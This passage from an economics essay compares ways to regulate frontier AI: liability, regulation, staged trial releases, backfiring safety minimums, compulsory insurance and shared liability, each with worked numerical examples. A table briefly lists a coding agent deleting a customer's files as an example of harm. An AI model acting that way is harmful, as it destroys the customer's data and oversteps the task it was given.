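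Shavell's *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* shows that negligence liability is cheaper to enforce than regulation, because a court examines a firm's conduct only after harm occurs. If one release in 100 causes an accident, a regulator that checks every release examines 100 times as many as a court does. The saving is modest for the most advanced AI, because only a few companies develop it. Saving money on enforcement is also a poor reason to wait for harm that nobody could repair.

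| Harm | Who knows more about the risk | Can a large developer pay? | Might it escape a lawsuit? | Better remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent deletes a customer's files | The developer | Usually | Unlikely | Liability |
| A criminal uses AI to defraud a stranger | Developers, banks and police each know part | Usually | Likely | Regulation, or lawsuits by states |
| AI causes a catastrophe | Nobody knows much, though officials may know more about attackers | No | Less likely if the source is clear | Regulation, with liability as well |

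Governments can use both regulation and liability. In Shavell's 1983 model, a regulator sets one safety standard for all firms because it can't tell which are more dangerous. Liability gives the more dangerous firms a stronger incentive to take precautions, but that incentive is too weak if some victims don't sue.

Suppose an accident would cost 49 at one developer and 289 at another, and spending x on care reduces the chance of an accident to 1/(1 + x). The total cost of care and expected accidents would be lowest, at 46, if the first developer spent 6 and the second spent 16. The table shows the lowest total cost under each system.

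| Chance that victims sue | Liability alone | Regulation alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 58 | 50 | 50 |
| 64% | 47.2 | 50 | 46.9 |

When few victims sue, the regulator should make both developers spend 12, and liability doesn't lead either to spend more. When most victims sue, the regulator should require only 6, which is the right amount for the less dangerous developer. The threat of lawsuits then leads the more dangerous one to spend 12.6.

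This is an argument against shielding developers from lawsuits because they meet a minimum standard. California's SB 813 proposed such a shield for developers that comply with standards set by third parties. In the example, a shield would lead both developers to spend only 6, and the total cost would rise from 46.9 to 60.3. The regulator could raise the standard to 12, but that would only bring the cost down to 50.

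### When developers are too optimistic

Economists often recommend a tax equal to the harm a product causes. Liability for all the harm works in much the same way. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) shows that this remedy can fail when developers and regulators disagree about the risk, even if developers can pay.

Suppose a product would earn its developer 100 but cause harm of 1,000 if it proved dangerous. The regulator puts the chance of danger at 20%, and the developer puts it at 5%. The developer expects to pay 50 for the harm and releases the product, while the regulator expects harm of 200. (In this model the developer's price captures the product's whole value to users, so there are no uncollected benefits to set against the harm.)

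The regulator could charge 200 in advance, which would stop the release. But it might be better to try the product on a limited number of people first. The best number depends on the ratio of the results' later value to the expected net loss during the trial. With one plausible parameter value in Guerreiro and colleagues' formula, doubling that ratio quadruples the best trial size. An optimistic developer expects good results, so it wants too many test users.

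A tax could offset this optimism only if the regulator knew how optimistic the developer was. If the regulator asked, the developer would pretend to be more pessimistic to pay less. With a single tax rate for all developers, most would run trials that were too large or too small.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose regulation in two stages. The regulator first either allows full release or limits the product to a set number of test users. After the test, it either allows wider release or orders the developer to withdraw the product. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because a developer at least as optimistic as the regulator will test on as many users as the limit allows. The policy also works if the developer couldn't pay for all the harm.

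Financial regulators already run trials like this. More than 50 have set up "sandboxes", in which companies test new products on limited numbers of customers, since Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced the idea in 2015. Anthropic also restricted the release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 to learn about the risks before wider use. This shows that a developer will sometimes limit a release voluntarily, but the limit it chooses may not be the one society would want.

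The two-stage policy is best only if the regulator's beliefs are right. If the chance of danger in the example really is 5%, blocking the product makes society worse off by 50 on average. The model doesn't show that officials judge AI risks better than developers do. The policy also relies on being able to withdraw the product. If that is impossible, the regulator can only allow or forbid the release based on its own estimate.

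The result also depends on how the economists set up the model. In an earlier version, Guerreiro and colleagues found that neither regulatory approval nor compulsory testing was enough, and that cheap tests combined with liability came close to the best outcome. In the 2026 paper, they still expect liability to work well where developers know much more than regulators, the two sides broadly agree about the risk, and courts enforce the law effectively.

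### A safety rule that makes products less safe

A rule can also fail because it applies to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a provider that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it, for example for medical use. The provider brings the model to some level of safety, and the specialist can then raise it.

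In their simplest example, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. In the table, the companies split the revenue equally.

| Rule | Safety the provider adds | Final safety | Provider's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
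| Provider must reach 0.50 and specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, the provider knows that if it does less, the product will be less safe and bring in less revenue. A rule for the specialist removes much of that worry. The provider can do nothing, and the specialist must still bring the product up to the minimum. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe than no rule would. Laufer and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen however the companies share the revenue, as long as both get some of it. (It doesn't happen in Tsoy's model, where a travel agency makes up for any safety the provider leaves out, with or without a rule.)

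Strict rules for both companies make the product twice as safe and both companies richer. The companies could not have achieved this through promises alone, because the specialist would gain by doing less once the provider had paid for its share. This gives companies a reason to ask for regulation even if they don't want to keep out competitors.

The model assumes that enforcement is perfect and that customers pay for safety, so it fits harm to customers, such as a chatbot's bad medical advice, much better than harm to strangers, such as a cyberattack. Within those limits, it gives legislators reason to be wary of regulating only the businesses that apply AI and setting the minimum safety standard slightly below what the industry already does. Such a law may be the easiest to pass because it appears to require almost no change from anyone.

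### Compulsory insurance and shared liability

Neither taxes nor lawsuits can make a developer pay more than it has. Compulsory insurance could make it pay in advance, through the premium, for damage beyond its assets. Suppose a developer with $100 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion accident. Without insurance, a precaution that halved the chance would save the developer $500 million a year on average. If the developer had to insure against the first $500 billion of damage, and the premium matched the risk, the same precaution would reduce the annual premium by $2.5 billion.

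As with other insurance, that works only if the insurer can observe the precaution. Trout adds that insurers have sometimes underpriced policies to win customers, or encouraged policyholders to tick boxes and hide information.

Trout therefore recommends requiring insurance only for catastrophic risks, with a specialised insurer for the few leading developers. Ideally this would be a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Developers could not use a "pure captive", an insurer owned by the company it insures, because the company would in effect be insuring itself. A mutual would have reason to inspect its members, since they would all pay for any one member's accident. But leading developers that owned the only insurer could set terms that newcomers couldn't meet, so a government would need to watch for the kind of monopoly that worried Demsetz.

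Friedman proposes shared residual liability, which makes developers pay for a catastrophe when the developer that caused it runs out of money. If a developer with $100 billion caused $400 billion of damage, the others would cover the remaining $300 billion, and a company with a one-fifth share would owe $60 billion. If the accident had a 1% chance of happening each year, halving that risk would save the company up to $300 million a year on average. It might therefore share safety tools with its rival or insist on an audit.

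The proposal requires that courts first hold the responsible developer liable and that rivals have some way to see and influence what it does. Friedman would base each company's share on its riskiness, so that safer companies owe less. However, the measures he suggests, including computing power, model size and revenue, reflect a company's size more than its care. A large developer that improved its safeguards would owe only slightly less.

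Sharing the cost could also make developers careless. Friedman's main answer is that the others would pay only after the responsible company had spent all its own money, so that company would be no better off than it is today. He would consider exceptions for a company whose collapse would set back safety research or leave its technology to a less careful owner. Such a company might have to repay the others over time. Even with shared liability, the developers might be unable to pay for an accident as costly as Covid-19, particularly if it made all their shares fall at once.

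### The case against new rules

Opponents of new rules can accept that the market fails and still argue that nobody yet knows which precautions work, so a detailed law would make companies spend money on today's guesses. Negligence and consumer protection law already apply to AI, and courts can judge a case once the facts are known. A regulator also has more reason to be strict than lenient, because the public will blame it for an accident it failed to prevent but will never hear of a useful product it discouraged. Once companies have paid to comply with a bad rule, they may defend it because it keeps competitors out.

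The strength of this case depends on whether governments correct their mistakes. Suppose a rule has a 60% chance of benefiting society by 10 a year and a 40% chance of harming it by 20 a year. On average, society loses 2 a year if the rule is permanent. If the government can find out after a year whether the rule is bad and repeal it if so, society on average loses 2 in the first year and gains 6 a year afterwards. The argument for releasing an uncertain product and learning from it can therefore apply to an uncertain rule too. An expiry date would help, since legislators would need votes to keep the rule rather than to repeal it.

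Ignorance is not a reason to reject incident reporting or outside testing, since both reduce it. Waiting for the courts makes sense only for harms that society can survive and that happen often enough to learn from.

Relying on existing law also has drawbacks. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, point out that courts make mistakes, which makes lawsuits unpredictable and discourages new companies and inventions. A developer that takes every worthwhile precaution but still has a 10% chance of wrongly losing a $1 billion case faces an expected cost of $100 million. A clear rule about what counts as careful could reduce that cost and encourage innovation. This is also the best argument for a liability shield, but it has to be weighed against the precautions a shield would discourage.

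AI Frontiers doubts that judges or state governments have the expertise to set good standards. In June 2025 legislators were considering more than 1,000 AI-related bills, most of them in the states, and a small company would struggle to follow dozens of different laws. AI Frontiers concludes that Congress should set uniform rules. That would reduce legal costs, but a mistake in a single national rule would affect everyone, and no state would have a different rule to compare it with.

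Demsetz's objection therefore applies to both sides. Anyone who says the courts will deal with AI has to defend courts as they are, with long delays and defendants who can't be traced. Van der Merwe and colleagues want to use tort law both before and after regulation arrives, and think it unwise to rely entirely on companies to regulate themselves.

### Where recent American proposals fit

Amodei's proposed waiting period for every frontier developer would address a race between them. He exempts smaller companies, which reduces the risk of shielding large ones from competition. He also wants to keep liability alongside regulation, which fits Shavell's model when enough victims sue. But if the problem is harm to third parties rather than competition, a fixed wait is a poor substitute for making developers pay for that harm, because it delays careful and careless companies equally.

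Altman and Brockman's proposal for shared limits also mainly addresses a race between developers. It resembles Guerreiro and colleagues' second stage in that the decision depends on evidence. We can't tell whether the rule would be too strict or too weak until someone sets the limits and decides who judges the evidence.

The New York and California laws on safety frameworks and incident reports mainly address missing information. They could help buyers, courts and future regulators, but they don't increase what a developer could pay after a catastrophe. Compulsory insurance or shared liability would address that limit more directly.
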